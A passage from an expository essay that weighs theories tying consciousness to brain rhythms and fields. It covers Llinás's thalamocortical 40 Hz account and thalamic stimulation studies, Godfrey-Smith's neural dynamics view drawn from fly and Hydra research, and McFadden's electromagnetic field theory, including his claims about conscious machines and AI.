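They inferred that the dreaming brain produces the same kind of activity as the waking brain but does not fit incoming sensations into it. That would explain why dreams can be vivid while the dreamer ignores noises in the room. Llinás and Denis Paré had already gone further in 1991, concluding that waking is fundamentally the same state as dreaming. In their view, the brain always generates experience from within, and the senses constrain that experience when a person is awake.

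The absence of a reset is good evidence that sounds affect the sleeping brain differently from the waking brain. It's weaker evidence about experience, because the study compared stages of sleep rather than reports of dreams. People woken from non-REM sleep often describe dreams too, which would be hard to explain if little 40 Hz activity meant no experience.

A later result in cats is more damaging. In 2013, Santiago Castro, Pablo Torterolo and colleagues used electrodes on the cortex to measure gamma coherence between cortical areas. Coherence was high when the cats were alert, moderate in non-REM sleep and almost absent in REM sleep. The same may not be true of people, and coherence between pairs of electrodes is a different measure from a pattern of magnetic fields across the head. But if it is true of people, the shared rhythm that supposedly unifies experience is missing during vivid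 dreams.

### Stimulating the central thalamus

Recordings can only show that a rhythm and a state of consciousness occur together. Several groups have stimulated the central thalamus directly to see whether consciousness follows.

In 2007 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported on a 38-year-old man who had spent six years in a minimally conscious state after a head injury. Patients in this state show small, inconsistent but definite signs of awareness. Surgeons placed electrodes in the central thalamus on both sides. Over six months the 100 Hz stimulation was alternately switched on and off, and the people assessing him did not know when it was on. During the periods of stimulation, he responded more often, controlled his limbs better and could take more food by mouth. The study involved only one man, and because he was already conscious to some degree, it does not show that stimulation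 can restore consciousness to someone who has lost it entirely.

Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, stimulated the central lateral nucleus, one of the intralaminar nuclei, in macaques under stable anaesthesia. The monkeys opened their eyes and moved while the current was on, and became unresponsive again after it stopped. The effect depended on the location and frequency of stimulation. *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* (2024) reproduces a map of 90 stimulation sites in one of the animals, along with an example of arousal at 50 Hz. Redinbaugh and colleagues also found that firing in the thalamus and in the deep layers of the cortex varied with the animals' level of consciousness. Those deep layers contain the cells that send signals back to the thalamus,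 so the finding lends some support to the theory that loops between the two produce consciousness.

*Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* (Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed picture of what changes. Under propofol, neurons in four areas of the macaque cortex slowed from 6–8 spikes a second to less than 1, then recovered to 1 or 2 when the dose was halved. The remaining spikes clustered in brief active periods within a slow wave of about 1 Hz. Synchrony between cortical areas rose at these slow frequencies and fell above 4 Hz. In 22 further sessions with two of the monkeys, Bastos and colleagues stimulated the central thalamus for 28.5 seconds at a time while still giving propofol. The animals woke, and the changes in the cortex reversed.

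A third group, led by Jordy Tasserie, added something closer to a test of awareness by measuring the brain's responses to violations of a pattern of sounds. Stimulating the central thalamus of anaesthetised macaques restored these responses, according to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026). That review adds that stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus had no comparable effect. However, *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* (2026) points out that the group scored the monkeys' behaviour during ventrolateral stimulation but didn't run the sound test.

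### Why waking an animal does not identify the experience

Together these experiments make a strong case that the central thalamus helps to make consciousness possible, but they don't show that the rhythm is the experience. A person deprived of oxygen also soon loses consciousness, and regains it if the oxygen is restored in time, but this shows only that consciousness depends on oxygen.

Stimulation changes many things at once. In the propofol experiments, it removed the slow waves, raised firing rates, restored faster coherence and caused the monkeys to open their eyes. Any of these changes could be what matters for consciousness, or none of them. To support the claim that the 40 Hz rhythm is identical to consciousness, an experimenter would need to disrupt that rhythm alone, without changing arousal or firing rates, and find that experience disappeared.

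As monkeys recovered from propofol without stimulation, slow-wave power tracked waking more closely than gamma power did. Slow-wave power was back to normal by the time they opened their eyes, whereas gamma power was still below its waking level in three of the four areas ten minutes later. Llinás could reply that his theory concerns coherence, not power, and that a weaker rhythm can still be coherent. That's fair, but accepting it means giving up the simple claim that more 40 Hz activity means more consciousness.

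Stimulation at 40 Hz doesn't seem to be special either. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency-selective control of cortical and subcortical networks by central thalamus*, used light to activate the central thalamus of rats. Sleeping rats woke when stimulated at 40 Hz or 100 Hz, while 10 Hz made animals stop moving, as in an absence seizure. Schiff's patient also improved at 100 Hz. Llinás could still be right, because the rhythm that follows may differ in frequency from the stimulation. Any fast stimulation might stop thalamic cells from bursting, after which the loops could produce 40 Hz by themselves. But the results are just as easy to explain if the thalamus only needs to fire fast enough to keep the cortex active.

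Bastos and colleagues defined the return of consciousness as the moment the monkeys opened their eyes and kept them open, but this measures wakefulness. Patients in a vegetative state also open their eyes, and doctors don't usually take that as a sign of experience. The monkeys probably were conscious, though, since much else about their brains had returned to normal.

Experiments on people who can describe what they feel avoid that problem, but they raise another problem for the division between content and binding. In *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulating the middle of the thalamus at 50 Hz changed the experience of 11 of 12 awake patients. They mostly reported bodily sensations and emotions, often unpleasant ones. If this region supplied only a shared rhythm, one would expect stimulation to disturb the unity or level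 of experience more than to add particular feelings. However, the current may have spread to neighbouring nuclei, and the region has strong connections with parts of the cortex involved in emotion.

### The thalamus and what a person sees

A better test of the theory keeps people awake and varies only whether they see something. Zepeng Fang and colleagues did this in 2025 with five patients who had electrodes in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex as part of treatment for chronic headache. The patients looked at faint striped patterns that they only sometimes saw, and used eye movements to report whether they had seen them. Fang and colleagues matched the eye movements for seen and unseen patterns, so that answering could not explain the difference in brain activity.

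According to Neuroscience News' summary, *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*, activity related to seeing appeared earlier and more strongly in the intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus than in its ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. When people saw the pattern, the thalamus and prefrontal cortex briefly synchronized, with the thalamus leading. Using this activity, a decoder distinguished seen from unseen patterns more accurately than it distinguished the directions of patients' eye movements. Fang and colleagues concluded that the intralaminar and medial nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception.

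This is the best human evidence that the non-specific thalamus does more than keep people awake, and on that point Llinás looks right. He looks less right about the frequency, because the synchrony followed the phase of a rhythm between 2 and 8 Hz, whose cycles last 125 to 500 milliseconds. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* (2022) also supports a slower rhythm, reporting that in six patients the phase of slow activity in the medial thalamus before a stimulus appeared predicted whether they would detect it. The theory could survive if the slow rhythm switches faster ones on and off. Fang and colleagues' finding that rhythms of different frequencies were linked gives this idea some support. But the rhythm shared by thalamus and cortex would then be the slow one, which can't divide experience into moments of 12 milliseconds.

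The study had only five patients, and PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* notes that medical need determined where the electrodes went, so the study could have missed important regions. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, alongside other recordings from inside the human brain, including a similar thalamic response to faces that people reported seeing. They accept that the central thalamus seems to act as a gate, but leave open whether its activity is part of the neural correlate of the experience, precedes the experience or results from it. Calling the thalamus a gate most naturally suggests that its activity precedes the experience, since a gate lets something through to somewhere else.

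Llinás's idea that pyramidal cells combine input at the top of the dendrite with input near the cell body has lasted better than his 40 Hz rhythm, and recent models of anaesthesia still use it. In one model described in the 2026 review of anaesthetic mechanisms, a network of such cells integrated the most information when diffuse input from the thalamus drove synchronous bursts whose timing varied, so the model does not depend on a steady rhythm.

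### A circulating rhythm and a simulated one

Llinás and Ribary called the 40 Hz activity a correlate of cognition, which leaves open whether a machine would need it to be conscious. A conventional chip could compute which signals arrive together, and that may be all that matters. But if consciousness needs the circulating activity itself, the computation would not be enough, since the chip might take a minute to compute a single cycle.

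Llinás's 2014 retrospective, *Intrinsic electrical properties of mammalian neurons and CNS function*, suggests that oscillations may affect conditions inside cells as well as communication between them. If so, a faithful copy of the loops might have to include some of the cells' chemistry. The two-loop theory itself requires only a rhythm that reaches many specialised circuits, and units that respond when the rhythm coincides with a specific signal. Engineers could in principle build both without living cells.

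## Godfrey-Smith's view that large-scale rhythms are the biological ingredient

An octopus has neither a thalamus nor a cortex, so if consciousness requires Llinás's loops, octopuses don't have it. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, doubts that consciousness depends on such details of vertebrate anatomy. The ancestors of vertebrates, insects and octopuses separated before complex behaviour evolved, and each group developed its own kind of brain. But in *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) points out that these different brains have similar large-scale electrical patterns, which in humans seem to be linked to experience. If all these animals feel something, the patterns are a candidate for what they have in common.

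### The neural dynamics of subjectivity

Godfrey-Smith calls his view the neural dynamics of subjectivity. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), a talk at New York University, he said that it has two parts and that he is unsure how they are related.

One part is about having a point of view. Animals sense their surroundings and act on them, and their sensing and acting guide each other. When an animal turns its head, for example, the scene shifts across its eyes, and its nervous system has to distinguish this shift from one caused by movement in the world. An animal that does this is already tracking the difference between itself and everything else.

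The other part is about how nervous systems work. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons, and large populations of neurons also produce slower, more diffuse electrical patterns, including brain rhythms. Much of this slower activity consists of ions crossing membranes in amounts too small to set off a spike. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that this combination of targeted signals and diffuse patterns is "pivotal to the biology of felt experience".

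Godfrey-Smith describes the account as speculative, and many neuroscientists would reject its second part because they regard brain rhythms as byproducts. Oscillators that influence each other, such as pendulum clocks, tend to synchronize whether or not this is useful. Neurons might do the same, with the rhythm speeding up or slowing down as the brain does other, more important work. His main evidence that rhythms do more than this comes from fruit flies, whose brains contain about 200,000 neurons.

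### Rhythms and attention in flies

In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view while recording from its brain. They found a beta response, at 20 to 30 Hz, and a slower wave. According to Godfrey-Smith, the beta response changed when the researchers used reward to make the object more important to the fly, but the slower wave did not. The beta response also depended on the object's shape and not on its contrast with the background, while the opposite was true of the slower wave. In a sleep-like state, the beta response was much weaker, but the slower wave was not.

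These differences suggest that the beta response depended more on the fly's interest in the object than on the light reaching its eyes. But with a single moving shape, attention to that object is hard to distinguish from general alertness. A later experiment gave flies a choice between two objects.

Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues recorded local field potentials in the central complex, a part of the fruit fly's brain involved in navigation and decisions (*Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked*, 2020). The flies were tethered inside a wraparound screen, and the researchers treated a fly's attempt to walk towards an object as a sign of attention to that object. Flies generally approached large objects and avoided small ones, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Fruit fly offers new insights into attention and sleep* (2020).

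The researchers made each object flicker at its own rate, a method called frequency tagging, to see which one the brain was responding to. If one object flickers five times a second and the other seven, the recording contains a 5 Hz component from the first and a 7 Hz component from the second. The component from the attended object grows.

The tags were slower than the fly's own beta rhythm, so Grabowska and colleagues could examine how the two were related in time. A 25 Hz rhythm completes five cycles for every cycle of a 5 Hz flicker. If each flicker cycle begins at the same point in the faster cycle, the rhythm is locked to the flicker. The researchers found that beta activity increased when flies paid attention, and that it locked to the flicker of the attended object.

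They then changed what the flies attended to. They had genetically altered the flies so that light activated a reward circuit in the brain, and they switched this circuit on when a fly was looking at the small object. When both objects were visible, the fly was now more likely to attend to the small one, and its beta rhythm locked to the small object's flicker. Since the objects hadn't changed, their size can't explain the difference.

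This is good evidence that the rhythm follows attention, but it does not show that the rhythm helps to produce attention. Godfrey-Smith makes this point himself, noting that the researchers manipulated the reward circuit and the rhythm changed with it. The circuit could have redirected attention by some other route, with the beta rhythm changing as a result. *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, a review from van Swinderen's laboratory, describes the circuit as an arousal system, so activating it probably changed several things in the brain. A more direct test would be to impose a 25 Hz rhythm on the central complex, locked to one object's flicker, and see whether the fly turned towards that object.

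Godfrey-Smith contrasts the fly work with experiments in people. Researchers used an electrical device on the scalp to make a slow rhythm more synchronized and found that memory improved. Those experiments did manipulate a rhythm, but measured memory rather than experience.

Inferring experience from attention also requires a further step. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* describes an increase in 20 to 30 Hz activity when flies associated an object with the smell of banana, and treats this as a hint that the fly may have experienced the object. But the review cautions that the activity might instead reflect an automatic process that sorts objects into ones to approach and ones to avoid. Godfrey-Smith is similarly careful, calling attention an "experience-relevant" property without treating it as proof that flies feel anything.

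### Experiential profiles

Godfrey-Smith's other argument starts from what experience is like. Some scientists hold that a person can be conscious of only one thing at a time. They often cite a driver who daydreams along a familiar road and then realises that many miles have gone by. On their account, the driver was conscious of the daydream but not of the road.

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, describes the driver differently. The driver attends mostly to the daydream, but the road, the hardness of the seat, a mood and how long ago the driver last ate all affect how it feels to be that driver. He uses the term "experiential profile" for the total way things feel to someone at a moment. Some parts of a profile may vanish too quickly for the person to remember or report them.

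A defender of the one-thing-at-a-time view could reply that attention switches between the daydream and the road too fast for anyone to notice. Godfrey-Smith accepts that he couldn't rule this out by introspection. He finds such switching less plausible for a driver with a song stuck in their head, because the song can give the driving a rhythm. Mood also seems to affect everything else a person feels, which is hard to explain if people experience only one thing at a time.

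He then compares experiential profiles with large-scale patterns of brain activity. These patterns arise spontaneously, and sights, sounds, touch and the state of the body all modify them. He draws on a review by Harris Kaplan and Manuel Zimmer, which found that activity related to an animal's current behaviour spreads through the whole brain, including areas usually classed as sensory. Signals from many sources can therefore alter the same pattern at once. He considers this kind of activity suited to explaining experience because both have many aspects at once.

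The resemblance gives him a reason to prefer his proposal to one from Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University who also suspects that biology matters to consciousness. Block has suggested that what matters may be how nervous systems alternate between electrical and chemical signals. Godfrey-Smith can see why evolution would favour this arrangement, since chemical synapses make it easier for a nervous system to change with experience, but he can't see how the arrangement would help to explain feeling.

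But the resemblance is very general. Wind, rain and passing boats all shape the surface of a lake at the same time, and nobody concludes that the lake has experiences. Godfrey-Smith can answer that his theory also requires a point of view, which a lake lacks. This rules out lakes but doesn't explain why the second ingredient has to be a rhythm. Spikes and synapses alone could also give a densely connected network an overall state that many inputs affect. His argument therefore gives more support to the idea that experience depends on bringing many influences together than to a special role for oscillations.

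A state can also have many causes without having many distinguishable parts. Sunshine, a heater and a crowd can all warm a room, but no one could recover their separate contributions from the temperature alone. In human experience, however, the song and the road remain distinct. Godfrey-Smith worries that his account may seem to solve the binding problem "for free", and he does not commit to a solution. He suggests that in animals with simpler nervous systems, experience might be a "multi-faceted wash" with few separate features.

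He has another worry about his own argument. Philosophers and scientists who emphasise the brain's spontaneous activity tend to be less troubled by the mind–body problem, and he suspects this may be partly because people think of anything active as alive, and therefore as something like a mind. If so, the account might feel more explanatory than it is. He also thinks the mind–body problem may look worse than it should to people who imagine the brain as a passive network that only responds to signals. So the resemblance is weak evidence until someone can match particular changes in the pattern to particular changes in experience, such as a shift in mood while attention stays on the same object.

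### Rhythms in animals without brains

*Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has at most a few thousand neurons and no brain, yet its nervous system produces rhythms. If *Hydra* feels nothing, rhythms can't be enough for consciousness. Nervous systems might produce them whether or not the animal is conscious.

Godfrey-Smith answers in part that the link between rhythms and attention, sleep and anaesthesia is also widespread, occurring in flies, bees and octopuses as well as people. The Queensland Brain Institute reports that flies have a stage of sleep in which their brains look awake although they respond little to the outside world. These findings make it less likely that the link is peculiar to mammals, but they don't explain the case of *Hydra*.

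Godfrey-Smith proposes that early nervous systems mainly coordinated movement, and that large-scale patterns of activity first evolved for this purpose. Later animals, with better senses and more mobile bodies, connected those patterns to what they saw and touched and to the effects of their own actions. *Hydra* has four separate nerve nets, each spread through the body and each with its own job. On this account, it has one ingredient of experience, the large-scale patterns, but little of the organisation that gives an animal a point of view.

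He does not conclude that *Hydra* is definitely unconscious, because he expects experience to have arisen gradually, without a sharp line between animals that have it and animals that don't. He compares experience to life. Viruses have some features of living things and lack others, and biologists can describe them fully without settling whether they are alive.

This answer is consistent, because an ingredient can be necessary without being sufficient. But if nearly every nervous system oscillates, we can't learn what the oscillations contribute by comparing species, since there are no animals without them. Godfrey-Smith discusses a hypothetical "chemical brain", proposed by the biologist Gáspár Jékely, in which cells broadcast many kinds of signalling molecule instead of sending spikes to particular targets. Such a system would be slow and would probably lack coherent rhythms. No known animal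 relies on one alone, however, so evidence that rhythms matter will have to come from changing them within a single animal.

### Block's objection about flickering lights

Block suggested to Godfrey-Smith that electric lights already change people's rhythms to some extent. Modern lighting exposes people to flicker at many frequencies, which might affect the brain's oscillations. If those oscillations matter a great deal to consciousness, the flicker should have obvious effects on experience, but it doesn't seem to. In the written version of the 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith replies only "Good question."

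*Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain*, a 2012 study by van Swinderen, found that the brain's response to a flicker depended on the fly's behavioural state, what it had seen before and how salient the flickering object was. If human brains are similar, a flickering ceiling light may have little effect on the brain rhythms of people who aren't attending to it. A response at the flicker's frequency also need not replace the brain's own rhythm, since both were present in Grabowska and colleagues' flies.

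Stronger flicker does affect experience. A bright strobe light at around 10 Hz makes many people see moving patterns and colours, even with their eyes closed. But the strobe also makes cells in the visual system fire, so these effects don't show that the rhythm itself is responsible.

Block's objection still has some force. Researchers use frequency tagging in people as well as flies, and a flicker that produces a clear rhythm in a person's EEG usually leaves that person seeing an ordinary picture that flickers. Evidently, some brain rhythms can change a good deal while experience changes only a little. Godfrey-Smith could reply that the rhythms that matter are those the brain generates itself, or those that coordinate distant areas. But he has not yet specified which rhythms matter or how much they must change to alter experience, so it is hard to say what result would count against his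 view.

### Machines and fields

IAI News published Godfrey-Smith's 2026 essay as *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, with an introduction suggesting that perhaps only living brains can be conscious. Godfrey-Smith himself allows that a machine might be conscious, but it would need to have large-scale rhythms, instead of only modelling them, and a real point of view. He thinks large language models lack both. He thinks a robot with good senses comes closer to having a point of view, so the main question is the physical nature of its control system. He expects lab-grown brain tissue and hybrids of neurons and electronics to raise practical problems sooner.

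Godfrey-Smith does not identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field or any other single physical quantity, and describes his view as based on a cluster of features. The large-scale activity he calls diffuse and somewhat holistic is the coordinated movement of ions across membranes and its interaction with spikes. Suppose someone could cancel the field in the space between neurons while leaving every membrane voltage and every spike unchanged. Experience would have to change if it were identical to the field, but nothing in Godfrey-Smith's account implies that it would.

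## McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information theory

Johnjoe McFadden, a biologist at the University of Surrey, identifies experience with the brain's electromagnetic field. On his view, cancelling the field would remove a person's experience and also change which neurons fired, because the field influences their firing. He first outlined the conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory in a book in 2000 and developed it in two papers in 2002. McFadden (2002), in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory*, counts as conscious only the part of the field whose information reaches the neurons that control movement, and which can therefore affect what a person does or says.

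### The loop from neurons to field and back

The loop starts with neurons firing in synchrony, because the field of a single neuron is weak and fades quickly. McFadden (2002), in *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain's Electromagnetic Field*, estimated how far it reaches. Heat alone makes the voltage across a neuron's membrane fluctuate by about 13 microvolts, so he looked for the distance at which one cell's spike would have an effect of that size on its neighbours. A model of pyramidal cells by Edward Vigmond gave 73 to 77 micrometres, which McFadden later rounded to 80. He assumed about 10,000 neurons per square millimetre in the plane of the firing cell, so a circle of that radius contains

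π × (0.08 mm)² × 10,000 ≈ 200 cells.

The field rises above the noise within this range, but it may change firing only within a much smaller one. McFadden (2023), in *Consciousness*, says that a field apparently has to reach 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre to influence firing, and that thousands or millions of aligned neurons must fire together to produce a field that strong. A single neuron is therefore unlikely to have much effect on its 200 neighbours.

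The field then combines the neurons' signals. Signals from cells that fire out of step largely cancel, so information from synchronous cells dominates the field, even though the neurons carry much other information. Each contribution fades with distance, so a pattern can spread across the brain only if further groups of cells join the synchrony and relay it. McFadden regards the combining of new signals with the existing field as a kind of analogue computation.

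In the third step, other neurons respond. Their membranes contain voltage-gated channels, which open or close depending on the voltage across them. Membranes resist current far more than the surrounding fluid does, so most of any voltage drop falls across them. McFadden estimates that this makes the field there about 3,000 times stronger. A field of 20 volts per metre, near the top of the range recorded in animal cortex, would become 60,000 volts per metre. Across a membrane 5 nanometres thick, that is 0.3 millivolts. (His first paper gives up to several millivolts, about ten times what its numbers imply, but his second lowers this to at most about one.) A resting neuron needs tens of millivolts to fire, so the field makes no difference to it, but the field might cause a neuron just below its threshold to fire.

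McFadden uses the field's limited influence on neurons to explain why people are conscious of so little. Membrane voltages vary over about 130 millivolts, and only cells within about 1 millivolt of the threshold are sensitive to the field, so he estimates that fewer than one neuron in a hundred can respond at any moment. But he also estimates that the field carries about a trillion bits per second, while conscious thought carries about 40. One hundredth of the field's information is still 10 billion bits per second, so most of the reduction must happen elsewhere in the loop.

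Finally, the field affects behaviour. McFadden thinks it acts mainly on cells in the cortex that start actions, such as speech, or store memories a person can report later. He identifies the will with this influence. A willed action feels different from an automatic one because the field helped to cause it. The will isn't free in the sense of being uncaused, since neurons produce the field. But consciousness influences what people do, contrary to the view of the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, who compared it to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no effect on the engine.

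Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s seem to contradict this account. Libet found that electrical activity in the brain began to build up about half a second before people were aware of intending to move. McFadden replies that the field is too weak at first to influence any neurons. He argues that as more neurons join the synchronous group, the field grows strong enough to help start or stop the movement, and that the person becomes aware of the intention at that point. This explanation is consistent with Libet's results, but it would be better supported if someone had measured when the field becomes strong enough and found that awareness began then.

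### The argument from physical integration

Even if the brain's own fields do influence firing in this way, the loop need not be conscious, since neurons might use fields simply as an extra means of communication. McFadden needs a separate reason to place experience in the field, and he gives it most fully in his 2020 paper and in McFadden (2023), in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*. The argument has five premises:

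1. Experience is integrated information. A person who recognises a face is aware of the eyes, nose and hair together.
2. Information is physical, as the physicist Rolf Landauer insisted, so integrated information must exist in some physical thing that holds all of it at one time.
3. Logic gates and neurons integrate information only over time.
4. Fields integrate information across space at a single moment.
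5. The electromagnetic field is the only known field that both extends across the brain and varies with the firing of neurons. The nuclear forces act only within atoms, and the brain's gravity does not change noticeably as it thinks.

McFadden concludes that experience is in the brain's electromagnetic field.

McFadden explains the third and fourth premises with an AND gate, a component whose output is 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. In an ordinary chip, the output follows the inputs, which may have changed by then, so the inputs and the result need never exist at the same time. An output of 0 doesn't preserve the inputs either, because it could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. A program that recognises an actress in a photograph combines thousands of such steps, and the first gates may be processing the next photograph by the time the last one produces her name.

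He then describes an AND gate made from a field. Two transmitters each either oscillate (1) or stay silent (0). Their fields overlap, and a receiver responds only if both are oscillating. For instance, if each oscillating transmitter adds 1 to the strength of the field and the receiver responds above 1.5, two transmitters trigger it with a total of 2, but one alone does not. The transmitters must oscillate in step, or their contributions would cancel. McFadden thinks this explains why consciousness goes with synchrony. The inputs and the result are present at the same time, and the receiver could in principle be anywhere that both fields reach.

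McFadden thinks neurons are like the gates in the chip. In a thought experiment from 2002, people replace the neurons that process a picture of an impossible triangle, a drawing whose corners each look normal but can't belong to a single solid object. They pass signals by shaking hands, and the last person announces what the picture shows. Each person knows about only a few handshakes, so nobody in the network sees the triangle or is puzzled by it. He finds it absurd that a network of neurons could be aware of more than a network of people. But functionalists already accept that no single neuron sees the triangle. They think the whole system does, so the thought experiment gives them no new reason to change their minds.

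The field gate also loses information. A total strength of 1 doesn't show which transmitter is active, and many different patterns of firing could produce the same field. McFadden accepts this and predicts that two patterns of firing that produced exactly the same field would feel exactly the same. A theory that identified experience with the firing itself would predict a difference, so this would be an excellent test, but it would be extremely hard to carry out in a living brain.

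The second premise is the weakest. Landauer's principle implies that information always has a physical form, but not that integrated information has to exist in one thing at one time. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. McFadden uses the example to show how an institution can combine applications, exam results and budgets through a chain of causes, with no single object that contains them all. A functionalist could say that experience is integrated in the same way.

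McFadden's reply depends on introspection. Everything in a conscious moment seems to be present at once, and he thinks only a field matches this. But he also cites an estimate that people perceive events as simultaneous if they occur within 75 to 100 milliseconds of each other. In that time, a 40 Hz rhythm completes three or four cycles, and neurons can exchange several rounds of signals. If events that far apart can seem simultaneous, the feeling of simultaneity is poor evidence that experience is integrated at a single instant.

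### Serial thought and learned skills

Even if the argument fails, the theory might gain support by explaining things that other theories don't. In *The CEMI Field Theory*, McFadden notes that people can ride a bicycle while whistling a familiar tune, but can't add two six-figure numbers while chatting to a friend. He argues that unconscious tasks can run at the same time because they use separate groups of neurons, whereas conscious tasks all use the same field and interfere with each other there, like ripples from two stones thrown into a pond.

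But ripples pass through each other and carry on unchanged. Many radio stations can share the same space because a receiver can pick out one frequency, so signals that add together in a field don't have to disrupt each other. McFadden could say that neurons respond to the total field and therefore mix up the tasks, but he would have to explain why they can't separate signals by frequency or location. He also says that he knows of no neuron-based theory that accounts for serial thought. Crick and Koch had suggested one explanation in 1990, that only a few separate rhythms can coexist. Global workspace theory gives another, that information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity system that makes it available to the rest of the brain.

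McFadden attributes the division between conscious and unconscious processing to evolution. He proposes that as neurons became more densely packed, they began to affect each other through their fields. Natural selection then made neurons more sensitive to the field where its influence helped the animal and less sensitive where it caused errors. This produced a conscious system that uses the field and an unconscious one that is largely unaffected by it.

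The same cells might also become more or less sensitive to the field from one moment to the next. Godfrey-Smith thinks a daydreaming driver still experiences the road a little, but McFadden treats the driving as unconscious. In his account, strong signals from other neurons determine whether each cell fires, so the field's weak effect makes no difference. If a child steps into the road, the usual routine no longer determines what to do, and many cells end up close to their firing thresholds. They become sensitive to the field, and the driver takes conscious control.

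This also gives consciousness a role in learning. In McFadden's account, when someone first learns the piano, the field gives small pushes to the cells that control the fingers. Connections between neurons tend to strengthen when the neurons fire together, so repeated pushes build a circuit that eventually works without the field. From then on, conscious attention would only disturb it, which could be why skilled players make mistakes when they think about their fingers. In 2002, however, McFadden knew of no data clearly showing that fields contribute to natural learning. Any theory in which attention guides practice and practice builds automatic circuits would predict much the same.

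### Seizures and the cerebellum

Epileptic seizures look like a counterexample. In an absence seizure, a person briefly loses consciousness while much of the brain produces a strong, regular rhythm at 2 to 4 Hz. If strong synchronous fields were all that mattered, the person should be more conscious than usual.

McFadden answers that such a regular field contains almost no information. If a field can take eight equally likely patterns, finding out which one has occurred provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But if the patterns always repeat in the same order, each one can be predicted from the one before, so observing it provides no new information. McFadden therefore expects the field to contain the most information when many fairly small groups of neurons are each synchronized, rather than when one enormous group fires together.

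That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory less simple. In 2020, McFadden had presented the theory's use of a single measurable quantity to separate conscious from unconscious information as an advantage. That quantity is the strength of the field changes that can affect firing. To account for seizures, the theory must also require a minimum amount of information, and he hasn't said what that minimum is. Seizures also aren't evidence for fields over neurons, since neurons locked into one repetitive rhythm carry little information themselves.

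The cerebellum raises a similar difficulty. It contains more than half of the brain's neurons, but its activity seems to be unconscious. McFadden points out that it barely shows up in EEG or MEG, and infers that it does not contribute its information to the brain's wider field. But a weak signal at the scalp may only mean that the cerebellum's fields cancel at a distance. Neurons respond to the field right next to them, and he reports that electrodes inside the cerebellum record local field potentials of typical size. So for the cerebellum to be unconscious on his theory, its fields would have to be unable to reach the parts of the brain that produce reports and voluntary actions.

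### Why only fields that affect behaviour count

McFadden holds that only some electromagnetic fields are conscious, just as only some matter is alive. In his theory, a conscious field must be complex enough to represent things and able to communicate what it represents. A toaster's field meets neither requirement. A radio broadcast carries complex information, but only what someone else has put into it.

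In 2002 McFadden used "consciousness" more narrowly than many philosophers do, which makes the requirement to communicate easy to misunderstand. He distinguished three levels of awareness, which he regarded as the same phenomenon in different physical systems. In his account, a single particle has a very limited awareness of its own state, and a field that contains complex information has "field awareness", or awareness of all that information together. He reserved "consciousness" for field awareness that can influence behaviour.

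In the same paper, McFadden imagined a conventional supercomputer as complex as a human brain. He predicted that it would not be conscious, but that its circuits would produce fields about as complex as the brain's, and that these fields would be aware of the information in them but unable to express it. He described awareness as what information is like from the inside, so the 2002 theory seems to allow that an ordinary computer could have experiences, as long as they don't affect what the computer does.

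His later papers are firmer. In 2020 he wrote that "no computer that computes solely through matter will ever be conscious", though he thinks a machine could be conscious if its own fields influenced its circuits. He also wrote that awareness is meaningless unless it can communicate. But this shows only that science would struggle to detect awareness without any effects, not that such awareness is impossible. A person who forgets a dream before waking can't report it, yet few people would conclude that the dream was never felt.

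### The claim that general intelligence needs a conscious field

McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, argues that general intelligence is "the gift of consciousness" and that conventional computers therefore cannot have it. Engineers design chips so that their components' fields do not disturb one another. On his theory, this limits computers to the kind of processing that people do unconsciously.

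McFadden gives three examples of problems that he thinks need a conscious mind because they have to be grasped as a whole. The first, from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, is working out how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle wheel. The second is seeing what is wrong with the impossible triangle, and the third is understanding a line by the war poet Wilfred Owen that compares red lips with bloodstained stones. McFadden expected a computer to conclude that Owen was comparing two shades of red. The poetry test is hard to run fairly because language models have usually learned from literary criticism as well as from poems.

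The claim seems to conflict with an earlier paper, from 2023, in which McFadden listed eleven tests for a theory of consciousness. One test was whether the theory can distinguish consciousness from intelligence, and he included computers, AI and the unconscious mind among the systems that deliver intelligence. He can avoid a contradiction by saying that only general intelligence requires consciousness, but then he needs to explain which abilities make intelligence general.

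McFadden's 2020 paper says that studies have linked consciousness to multi-step calculation, strategic planning, understanding language and creativity. By late 2026, AI systems on conventional chips could do much of this. In October, OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result, which OpenAI also published in a form a computer can check, was not a routine calculation, because it implies two other central conjectures in analysis. McFadden could reply that proving theorems is still a specialised skill and that freeing a rope requires an understanding of physical objects. But that would be a much narrower claim than his 2025 one, and it would leave out several of the abilities he listed in 2020.

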